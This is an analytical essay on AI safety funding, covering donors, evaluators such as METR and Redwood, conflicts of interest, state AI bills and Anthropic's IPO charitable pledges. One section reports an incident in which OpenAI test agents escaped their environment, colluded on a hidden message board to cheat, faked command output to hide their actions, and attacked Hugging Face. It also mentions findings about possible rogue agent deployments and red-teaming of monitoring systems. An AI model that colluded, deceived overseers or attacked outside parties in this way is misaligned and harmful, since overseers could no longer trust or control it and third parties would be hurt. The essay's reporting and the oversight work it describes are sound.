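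These figures are rough because many are best guesses and some money is counted twice, when one funder on the list gave it to another. Coefficient Giving's figure adds up the public grants from two of its funds, one of which covers global catastrophic risks in general. It also looks high compared with the total of about $580 million that Coefficient Giving had put into AI safety by late 2025. But if the true figure for 2025 were only $200 million, Coefficient Giving would still have supplied 56% of the smaller total. *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities* similarly estimated in 2024 that more than half of philanthropic money for AI safety came from Good Ventures. These shares exclude spending by governments and the companies themselves.

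Tallinn's share is small, but his fund concentrates on AI. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* sorted the 89 organisations the fund chose in 2025 by what they do and found that about $29 million of the roughly $34 million (86%) went to AI.

Coefficient Giving admits that the concentration of funding is a problem. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), it said that it and Good Ventures provided "a concentrated share" of the field's philanthropy, and it asked other donors to correct its blind spots. It said, for example, that it had been slow to put more money into technical safety research as models improved. Many of its grantees want only a minority of their income to come from one donor, so each dollar from another donor can allow Good Ventures to give about one more.

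Three of the groups that assess frontier companies have received money from these donors, in very different proportions.

Redwood Research, a nonprofit in Berkeley, works on ways to keep AI systems under control even if they try to escape it. Coefficient Giving awarded it $36,566,000 in November 2025, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. The newsletter article *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports from tax filings that Redwood's revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, when it spent $2.9 million. The new grant would cover more than twelve years of spending at that rate, though Redwood presumably plans to grow. Because its income is so irregular, Redwood has good reason to care what its largest donor thinks.

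SaferAI grades twelve AI companies on 65 criteria that it adapted from risk management in aviation and nuclear power. According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, Tallinn is its main funder.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) measures what AI agents can do without human help and, more recently, whether they might act against their developers' wishes. It started inside Christiano's Alignment Research Center. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced its first large institutional funding, about $17 million from a group of donors brought together by the TED conference organisation. METR's *Updates* record that it raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Its published funding sources include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Britain's AI Security Institute, and grants that Tallinn's fund recommended, but not Coefficient Giving. METR therefore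 depends much less on the movement's main donors than Redwood does.

### How the conflict of interest arises

The objection to these arrangements has three steps:

1. A donor or grantmaker has a stake in a company. Tallinn and Moskovitz bought shares in Anthropic, and Karnofsky, who used to run Open Philanthropy, works there and is married to its president.
2. The same donor or grantmaker pays a group that assesses the company. The group knows that a harsh verdict could cost its sponsor money or embarrass the sponsor's friends.
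3. The group also needs the company's cooperation, because it cannot test an unreleased model or read an agent's private reasoning without permission.

A donor's shares would make an evaluator gentler on Anthropic than on OpenAI, since these donors are known to have large stakes in Anthropic. Dependence on companies for access would make the evaluator gentle with any company that grants it.

However, donors do not always fund what would make them richer. According to *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, Tallinn's priorities for his fund include speed limits on AI development, liability laws, committees with a veto, and off-switches. Most of these would probably lower the value of his Anthropic shares, so he seems to care more about the danger than the money, though an evaluator who wants another grant from him can't be sure of that.

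### What rules the evaluators set themselves

METR does not accept payment from AI companies, and it refuses donations that employees of frontier companies make or direct. Its earlier rule was less strict. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that it would take money from such employees if they were not senior decision-makers and together supplied less than half its funding. She also wrote that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". METR promises to disclose in its assessments any conflict it cannot remove.

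As METR summarises it, the rule stops an Anthropic engineer from giving $1,000 but not a fund financed by Tallinn, even though Tallinn's shares are worth billions. The companies also give METR free use of their models, and METR used an estimated $400,000 worth in its investigation at OpenAI.

Redwood takes no payment for independent assessments. SaferAI has published no conflict-of-interest policy, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, and an Anthropic researcher on its advisory board advises it on how it rates companies.

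Apollo Research, another evaluator, thinks refusing fees is the wrong model for the long run. In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it argued that evaluators should be fairly paid, as their counterparts in larger and more established industries are. A company can stop paying fees just as a donor can stop giving, so either model gives the funder influence over the evaluator, though with donor funding that influence at least lies outside the company being tested.

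The companies' own rules may matter more than these funding ties. According to OpenAI's answers in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), outside evaluators can publish what they like about a model already on sale, but those who test it before release need OpenAI's approval. OpenAI also has "the final say" on what goes into the system card, the safety document it publishes with each model. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. METR said so at the top of the report, and added that no other report on its website had needed such approval.

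### The investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack when some of them broke out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood to investigate but asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) explains that the agreement let the investigators study what the agents did and why, but not whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the breach had spread, or how good OpenAI's own inquiry was.

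Those questions would embarrass managers most. The agents had been using unsanctioned message boards since May, and the compromise of OpenAI's systems continued after 13 July, so the investigators missed both the beginning and the end of what happened.

The team was also small. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) names two METR employees, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt. Cotra had previously worked at Open Philanthropy. The three spent six days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI had planned for two days but let them come back twice when they needed more data.

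Within these limits they published findings that reflected badly on OpenAI. About 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated from one another had used a hidden message board to help each other cheat, and around 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. More than 7% of the transcripts contained fake command output that agents had produced while experimenting with ways to hide what they were doing. According to Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the investigators also concluded that Hugging Face survived because many of the attacking agents stopped running. They thought OpenAI had probably shut down the test without realising what the agents were doing, which a company trying to show that it was in control would not have chosen to publish.

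OpenAI could redact the report, but METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions except where the report said so. One commenter on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, wrote that no other industry would call such a report independent, because OpenAI could decline to invite the investigators next time. Others pointed out that the investigators could not question the model behind about 95% of the activity, because OpenAI had locked that model away. The investigators had also relied mostly on another OpenAI model to read the transcripts, and that model had played a small part in the attack. In one case an AI reviewer described an agent's deliberate deception without making clear that it was malicious. METR noticed the error and reported it.

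The commenters are right that OpenAI got the credit for an independent inquiry while deciding what the investigators could ask. But the investigators don't appear to have softened their findings, and they listed the questions they had not been allowed to answer. Greenblatt said they took no payment and had not seen OpenAI's own report before it came out. They also kept their access after criticizing OpenAI, at least at first. METR's president, Chris Painter, sent written testimony about the incident to the US Senate in September. In October METR reported that one of its employees and one of Redwood's had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents and had found several new weaknesses.

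### How METR treated Anthropic

METR ran the same kind of exercise at Anthropic, which is a better test than the evidence above of whether donors' shares get the company gentler treatment. In March 2026 METR reported that a staff member had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems and had found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic, in which Tallinn holds shares, got much the same treatment as OpenAI, and METR published the Anthropic result seven months before the OpenAI one.

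METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study of the strongest internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between March and June. It concluded that agents working inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that run on their own without any human knowing. METR did not single out Anthropic's rivals, and the finding was inconvenient for Anthropic and its early investors because the company was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time.

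METR also tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release and published a summary on 22 September 2026, the day Anthropic launched the model. Customers could read the findings when they started using the model, but outsiders could not use them to argue for a delay. No company is publicly known to have cancelled a release because of a METR evaluation.

SaferAI's record is harder to interpret. It ranks Anthropic first, as a critic would expect of a group funded by an Anthropic investor, but it has also lowered Anthropic's score three times, from 2.2 to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5. A score that low does little to promote the company, and Anthropic may have earned its lead over companies that publish less about their safety work.

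The evidence of favouritism is therefore weak. Donors may still have influence through their choice of which evaluators to fund. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* quotes the founder of Coordinal Research, a small safety organisation that unsuccessfully asked Coefficient Giving for $1 million, describing the field as "effectively one big funder, and your job is to convince them". A grantmaker that prefers cooperative testing to confrontation could produce a field of honest evaluators who rarely demand that a company stop, without ever asking anyone to change a finding. Rejected applicants often blame the funder, so one founder's complaint can't establish that this has happened.

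Without these donors, there would probably have been fewer evaluators, and companies would have funded more of those that existed. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, made this point in defending the Redwood grant, TNW reported. He argued that government moves too slowly and that "you don't necessarily want [the companies] regulating themselves". By 2026, METR's broader list of supporters suggested that other donors would pay for this work, but few of them were interested when effective-altruist money first arrived.

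METR has also changed the companies' written policies by working on the idea behind Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the similar policies that other developers adopted. The donors who supported this work can claim real influence over what the companies promised, though Anthropic dropped its promise to pause when keeping it became burdensome.

### Fellows and think tanks in Washington

Lawmakers can compel companies to act, whereas evaluators can only publish their findings. Open Philanthropy started funding AI policy work in Washington years before Congress took much interest. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) described the result. In 2022 Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for the first fellows of what became the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that pays experts' salaries while they work in government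 or at think tanks. By autumn 2023, the three senators Majority Leader Chuck Schumer relied on most for AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was planning a licensing system for AI companies, had a fellow who came directly from OpenAI.

The think tanks received much more money. Open Philanthropy gave the Georgetown centre where Toner worked $55 million before its launch in 2019 and another $42 million in 2021. In the spring of 2023 it gave RAND $15.5 million for research on AI and biosecurity, to be spent at the discretion of RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny. He became an Anthropic trustee soon afterwards.

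In Politico, Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, said the network was drawing attention away from harms AI was already causing, such as bias and loss of privacy, and toward speculative disasters. Tim Stretton, of the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, objected to fellows working on laws in which their funder had an interest through its ties to OpenAI and Anthropic.

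Horizon answered that it did not pick fellows for their views or place them in particular offices. But an Open Philanthropy document last updated in August 2022 said the programme would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, and also that it valued ideological diversity. Open Philanthropy called the idea that it was after money "misguided", and Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic into philanthropy.

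In *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, a second Politico report from the end of 2023, some researchers said the money shaped their own work. Nancy Connell, a biosecurity researcher, said her former superiors at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security pressed staff to describe problems as catastrophic to win grants from Open Philanthropy. The centre replied that its work on large biological threats began before the first grant. Connell's account supports the complaint about attention better than the complaint about profit, because AI companies gain little from university research on pandemics.

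The network's clearest success was President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. RAND played a crucial part in drafting it, according to the same report. The order required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025.

### Would safety rules protect the leading companies?

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gets its regulators to serve its interests instead of the public's. In 2023 the argument over capture was about licensing. Altman had asked Congress to license developers of advanced AI, and RAND's Jeff Alstott had sent around a detailed licensing proposal, which he said he had shared with about 40 congressional staff. He asked recipients to keep it off the public internet, and RAND later said this was because it was unfinished. Raji warned that only a few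 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, could meet the terms of a licence.

Raji's warning makes economic sense. If complying with a rule cost every company $5 million a year, a start-up with $20 million in revenue would lose a quarter of it, while a company with $20 billion would lose 0.025%. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, replied that rules for frontier models would burden only companies that already had vast resources. Who is right depends on whether small companies have to comply. A licence that every company needs protects the leaders, but exempting companies with less than $500 million in revenue mostly removes that advantage, though the rule may still discourage a company that is close to the threshold.

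Anthropic did not support licensing, which its co-founder Jack Clark said in June 2023 "looks like picking winners". But Matheny recommended licensing to Congress around the time he became an Anthropic trustee, so the network wasn't simply repeating the company's position. The economist Robin Hanson, a former effective altruist, told *DC vs. Silicon Valley* that many in the movement think a few closely watched companies are safer. They could want a concentrated industry for reasons unrelated to their donors' shares, though the leading companies would still benefit.

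In October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a frenzy of state laws that he said was hurting start-ups. Dario Amodei answered that the California law Anthropic had just supported exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue.

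The companies' positions on the main state bills give a better test than either man's statement.

| Bill | Main demands | Safety campaigners | OpenAI | Anthropic | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California, 2024 | Safety plans, a way to shut models down and outside audits, for models costing over $100 million to train; the state could sue | The Center for AI Safety's political arm co-sponsored it | Opposed it | Objected to the first version, then said the benefits of the amended one probably outweighed its costs | Governor vetoed it |
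| SB 53, California, 2025 | Published safety frameworks, reports of serious incidents and protection for whistleblowers | Encode, a campaign group that students founded, co-sponsored it | Did not endorse it; asked the state to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead | Endorsed it | Governor signed it |
| RAISE Act, New York, 2025 | Safety plans and reports of serious incidents within 72 hours | Encode campaigned for it | Welcomed the version the governor signed | Criticised the legislature's version, then welcomed the signed one | In force from January 2027 |

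The Center for AI Safety had received $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy in late 2022, so SB 1047 is the closest example of a bill written with help from the movement's money. If strict rules protected the leading companies, those companies should have been the bill's strongest supporters. Instead, OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Anthropic came to view it favorably only after the bill's author had weakened it. The governor's reason for vetoing it also counts against the idea that it protected the leading companies, because he objected that it applied only to the largest and most expensive models.

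SB 53 left out the audits and the power to sue over catastrophes, and Anthropic endorsed it. It mostly required large developers to publish a safety policy and report on their models, which Anthropic already did voluntarily. New York's governor cut the RAISE Act back to match California's law more closely before signing it, and both companies then welcomed it.

The record suggests a milder form of capture than the one Sacks described. The companies accepted light rules and helped to block or weaken burdensome ones. Anthropic accepted more rules than OpenAI did, but no law it endorsed would have forced it to stop training a model. The laws exempt rivals below the revenue threshold, so they do little to protect Anthropic from those companies.

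The charge has more force against California's SB 813. The bill would have the state approve private bodies, now usually called independent verification organisations, to check AI companies. The original version would have let a certified developer use its certificate as a defence in some lawsuits. A large company can easily pay for certification, and legal protection is worth most to a company with billions to lose. CSIS's *METR Investigates OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident and California Legislature Advances IVO Framework*, a podcast from a Washington think tank, discussed the bill alongside METR's work at OpenAI. State approval would give evaluators a recognised role that did not depend on donors, but if the companies chose and paid them, they would have the same incentives as an accountant who wants to keep a client.

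### Subpoenas and campaign money

The companies disagreed most about who should make the rules. In 2025 Congress considered banning states from regulating AI for ten years. OpenAI had asked the federal government for relief from state laws, while Amodei and most safety groups publicly opposed the ban. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1.

That autumn OpenAI's relations with the groups turned hostile. As part of its legal fight with Musk, it subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, including Encode, the Midas Project (a small watchdog group) and the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn co-founded. Nathan Calvin, Encode's lawyer, said a sheriff's deputy had come to his home with a demand that covered his private messages about SB 53. OpenAI said that Encode had backed Musk's side in court and that it wanted to know who was funding the campaign. OpenAI could fairly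 ask this of a group that had joined the case, but messages with legislators about a safety bill had little to do with Musk's donations. Even OpenAI's head of mission alignment, Joshua Achiam, wrote publicly that it did not look great.

The subpoenas are hard to reconcile with critics' view of the movement's groups and the companies as one bloc, since OpenAI was using its lawyers against people from the same circles that had once given it $30 million. They are also a problem for defenders, because the old ties did not protect the groups and apparently gave them no private way to settle the matter.

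Both sides then turned to elections. In August 2025 the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a political committee with more than $100 million to support candidates who prefer light national rules to state laws. Brockman gave his own money, and OpenAI said it was not contributing. The committee's first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress.

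In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a rival group led by two former members of Congress, a Democrat and a Republican. The group supports candidates who favour AI safeguards, and a committee linked to it spent money to help Bores. Anthropic was now openly funding the kind of policy that movement-linked donors had once paid others to develop. Its gift was nearly seven times what Open Philanthropy had set aside for the first Horizon fellows.

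## Company wealth returning to the movement

The movement's donors once put money into AI companies, and money has now begun to flow back. Anthropic's founders and staff own shares worth an enormous sum and have promised to give much of it away, many of them to causes that effective altruists favour. Their interest in charity is older than the company. KSL reports that Jared Kaplan and Dario Amodei, while doctoral students, shared a car to a fellowship event and discussed which charitable causes could do the most good. The early investors can therefore claim to have increased the wealth available for donations, but they can hardly claim to have inspired the giving.

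### What the shareholders have promised

The seven founders have pledged to donate 80% of their wealth, according to Fortune (2026), though KSL describes the pledge as 80% of their equity. Together they hold 1.70 billion shares, based on the prospectus figures in Financial Express. At the $83 offer price, 80% of those shares would be worth $113 billion, close to KSL's figure of $112 billion, and each founder would keep about $4 billion. Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet* notes that the pledges are voluntary and that the founders can withdraw them.

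Employees can pledge shares to charities of their choice. Anthropic adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving staff and one for each pledged by newer staff. About half the employees take part, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). The company's other shareholders bear the cost of the match, because it slightly reduces their stake. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027.

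The third promise comes from the company itself. Anthropic has put 5% of its shares, about 847 million, into a Public Benefit Fund, which may give money to charities or directly to groups of people, such as workers who lose out to AI. The fund's shares carry no votes, and Anthropic says it will not use them for lobbying or political giving. That pledge covers only the fund, and Anthropic separately gave $20 million to Public First Action to "raise the salience" of the debate over AI policy.

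The board may also add 2% of the company's shares to the fund each time Anthropic's value rises by half. If the board first did so at $124.50 a share, the fund would hold 7% of the company, worth about $148 billion, more than double its $70 billion value at the offer price. The board doesn't have to add the shares, but the arrangement gives anyone who hopes for the fund's money an unusually strong reason to want a higher share price.

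The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic owns outright. An American private foundation must publish its tax returns and spend roughly 5% of its assets a year, which would be about $3.5 billion for a foundation of this size. Anthropic's fund has no such minimum. Sarah Wolfolds, who studies nonprofits at Cornell, said in The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude* that the drawback of this flexibility is that the company keeps the decisions and chooses what to disclose. In October, Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund* noted that Anthropic had not yet explained who would govern the fund, who could receive money or when.

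### Money paid, pledged and estimated

TechCrunch estimates that $156 billion might eventually reach charity. According to UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, the total consists of $80 billion for the fund, $23 billion in employees' gifts and $53 billion in matching shares, all valued at about $95 a share. It excludes the founders' pledges. At the offer price, the same shares would be worth about $136 billion.

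The $53 billion is the best-supported figure after the fund, because Anthropic's prospectus says it reserved more than 550 million shares to match pledges made before 30 September. The employees' $23 billion is TechCrunch's estimate. If that estimate is right, the company will add about $2.30 for each dollar its staff give, so roughly two-thirds of the pledged value must come from longer-serving employees, who get the three-for-one match.

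| Money | Status in late November 2026 | Calculation | Value at $83 a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledges | Voluntary promise | 80% of 1.70 billion shares | $113 billion |
| Public Benefit Fund | Shares set aside, mostly unspent | 847 million shares | $70 billion |
| Matching shares | Reserved, but due only if employees give | about 558 million shares | $46 billion |
| Employees' gifts | Pledged; the amount is an estimate | about 242 million shares | $20 billion |
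| Gift to San Francisco | Paid, from outside the fund | cash | $50 million |

The known payments are tiny compared with the promises. The fund's first announced commitment is $200 million, about 0.3% of the fund's value, to study AI's effect on workers. The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’* reported that Anthropic had announced that money before it created the fund. TNW reports that Anthropic has also committed $150 million from its ordinary budget to place 1,000 fellows in nonprofits. It will pay the fellows and give at least 400 host organisations $10,000 each and free use of Claude. The free use may also win Anthropic customers.

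Employees may add another delay by giving through a donor-advised fund, an account for charitable giving. Donors can't take back money they put in the fund, but it doesn't reach a charity until they recommend where it should go. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told KSL that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". But he expects AI donors to feel more urgency than earlier ones, because they see both extreme danger and great promise in the technology.

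### A charity waiting for shares

Suppose an early Anthropic employee promises to give a charity 25,000 shares next year and the company matches them three for one. The charity expects 100,000 shares in total, and other donors give it $1.7 million in cash.

| | Share price $83 | Share price $41.50 |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 Anthropic shares | $8.30 million | $4.15 million |
| Other donors | $1.70 million | $1.70 million |
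| Budget | $10.00 million | $5.85 million |

A 50% fall in the share price would cut this charity's budget by 41.5%. If it had already hired staff for a $10 million budget, it would have to dismiss about two in five of them or raise $4.15 million elsewhere. It could sell the shares the day they arrived, so most of the risk comes between the promise and the gift.

Finding more donors at Anthropic would not protect the charity much against a fall in the company's share price. Ten employees who each promise 10,000 shares have their own opinions, but if the price halves, all their gifts lose half their value. The charity could protect itself by budgeting for a much lower price, or by seeking donors whose wealth does not depend on AI.

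The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing* reports that Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and were trading at $82.78 on 24 November. At the opening price, the founders' pledges were worth about $152 billion, four times the $37.8 billion that Transformer calculated from the company's $380 billion valuation in February. Over the next five days, they lost about $39 billion in value.

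Some of the expected money is already influencing budgets. In July Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion, partly because it expected others to give much more to global health. Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting pandemics, argued on the movement's forum that if a charity will receive much more money next year, a dollar given now is worth more than one given then. He said he would probably time his own donations accordingly. That is sensible for one donor, but if many give early and the share price then collapses, charities will lose the new money just after the old donors have run out of money to give.

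### What FTX's collapse did to grantees

Charities close to the movement have already relied on one fortune that disappeared. Before FTX went bankrupt, its foundation's Future Fund had promised them grants, some of which were never paid. Other charities had received their grants but faced demands to return them, known as clawbacks. A bankrupt company's estate can try to recover money that the company gave away when it could not pay its debts, and FTX owed billions to its customers.

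Kaufman told Transformer that Anthropic's employees earned their shares legitimately, so nobody would claw back their donations even if the whole AI industry collapsed. Anthropic also sells a real product and has revenue. This is a good answer to the worry about clawbacks, the worst part of FTX's collapse for its grantees, who lost money they had already spent. It is much less reassuring for a charity that has hired people because of a promised donation, since legitimately earned shares can also lose value. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, which funds research on wild animal welfare, says effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on one funder. By that standard, Anthropic's many shareholders should perhaps count as one funder, because their wealth depends on the same company.

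### Incentives for grantees and donors

A charity that expects a gift of 100,000 shares loses $100,000 for every dollar the price falls. A malaria charity faces only a financial risk, but a group that works on AI policy also has a conflict of interest, because a law that forced Anthropic to stop training models would probably cut the value of the gifts paying for the group's campaign. TNW argues that a fall in AI shares would shrink the money for auditing AI just as the need for audits grew. That would be true if the shares fell after a serious accident, or if a company short of money began to neglect safety, but if they fell because the technology had stalled, there would be less to audit.

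Anthropic's 2026 safety policy recommends independent reviewers with no financial interest in the company, but this has not settled the problem. Karnofsky acknowledged that Anthropic's employees "could be a major source of donations" for the nonprofits that might do the reviewing. METR turns down such donations, but a group with fewer supporters might not be able to afford to.

A donor who gives away his shares removes only part of his conflict of interest. A founder who has pledged 80% has much less to gain personally from a high price, but the price still affects how much good his donations can do. If a strict new rule cut Anthropic's value by 10%, the founders' pledges would shrink by $11.3 billion, more than five times what Coefficient Giving expects to spend in 2026. Someone who believes that money would save many lives has an unselfish reason to oppose the rule, and might find it easier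 to act on that reason than on greed. Karnofsky, who writes safety policy, has this kind of conflict because his wife's pledge is worth about $16 billion at the offer price. Still, a donor who thinks AI might kill everyone could decide that the rule is worth the lost billions.

### Who is likely to receive it

TechCrunch's interviews with employees and charities suggest that much of the money will go to effective altruist organisations and AI safety research. The number of committed adherents looks small. Dagens PS, citing the Financial Times, reports that just over 60 current and former employees have signed the movement's giving pledge, while Anthropic employs about 5,300 people. But early employees have the most shares and the best donation match, and several of the people closest to the movement joined early, so adherents may direct a larger share of the money than their share of the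 staff.

Transformer expects the advisers who already serve such donors to benefit, including Longview Philanthropy, the Astralis Foundation and Coefficient Giving, whose funds are open to people giving more than $250,000 a year. Transformer has an interest here, because Longview has donated to its publisher. It thinks groups that oppose the companies outright, such as PauseAI and MIRI, will get little. A commenter on the movement's forum predicted that donors from the industry would be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them". Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, says Coefficient Giving already refuses to fund her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests".

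Not all of the money will follow the movement's priorities. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that at least one founder would soon give to Trump Accounts, a government savings programme for American children. Effective altruists would be unlikely to rank that above malaria nets, though it might earn Anthropic some goodwill in Washington.

In *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), Alexander Berger, the organisation's chief executive, spoke of roughly $40 billion a year in donations, or "four or five Gates Foundations", which would still be less than a tenth of American giving. His figure rests on an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, who put the charitable assets of the OpenAI Foundation and of Anthropic's founders and staff at $370 billion and assumed they would spend 10% a year. At 5%, the annual sum would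 be $18.5 billion, so the forecast depends as much on how quickly the money is given as on what the shares are worth.

Berger said he had "basically no idea" how much money would come to Coefficient Giving, because Anthropic's donors are separate individuals. When asked, he denied that Coefficient Giving was the "Anthropic Foundation" and said it lacked the "personal stakes" that others had in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI. He is right about personal profit, at least for Moskovitz and Tuna, who moved their Anthropic shares into a nonprofit. But Smith calls Coefficient Giving a favourite of Anthropic's executives and expects it to be one of the two main channels for the new money. An organisation that hopes to advise these donors has a reason not to offend them, even if its staff own no Anthropic shares.

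### Should a few shareholders choose?

The philosopher Peter Singer told KSL that the new wealth was a "once-in-a-lifetime kind of opportunity" to reduce extreme poverty. Some charities are already preparing to spend it. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households by mobile phone, has spent months working out what would stop it from growing quickly. One obstacle was that many recipients have no phone, so it has arranged to supply far more phones at about $15 each.

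Berger focuses on what governments leave undone. He says some of the work of USAID, the American aid agency, was "amazing" before the government "catastrophically cut" it. He also argues that private donors should support causes that have a strong ethical argument but that most voters would never back, such as the welfare of farmed animals. He says AI safety groups like Redwood also train experts whom regulators could later hire.

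Wolfolds worries about the charities that the donors do not choose. "Nonprofits tend to reorient their programs toward where the money is," she said, and other causes can suffer. Alice Crary's objection to large foundations also applies here, because a few people made rich by one technology would decide which problems deserve attention. Berger's defence is strongest for giving that helps people and animals with no vote in America. It is weaker for AI policy, because AI affects everyone, including the voters whose representatives write the laws, and the donors' fortunes depend on those laws.

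Critics have proposed giving the public the money instead, or control over it. Elon Musk, whose company competes with Anthropic, recommended handing the fund's shares directly to the public. Each of about 340 million Americans would get two and a half shares, worth about $207 at the offer price. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a national sovereign wealth fund, which is a state-owned investment fund. Either plan would answer the complaint that a few shareholders set the priorities. But the American public would probably spend most of the money on Americans, and much less would reach the people in extreme poverty whom Singer wants it to help.
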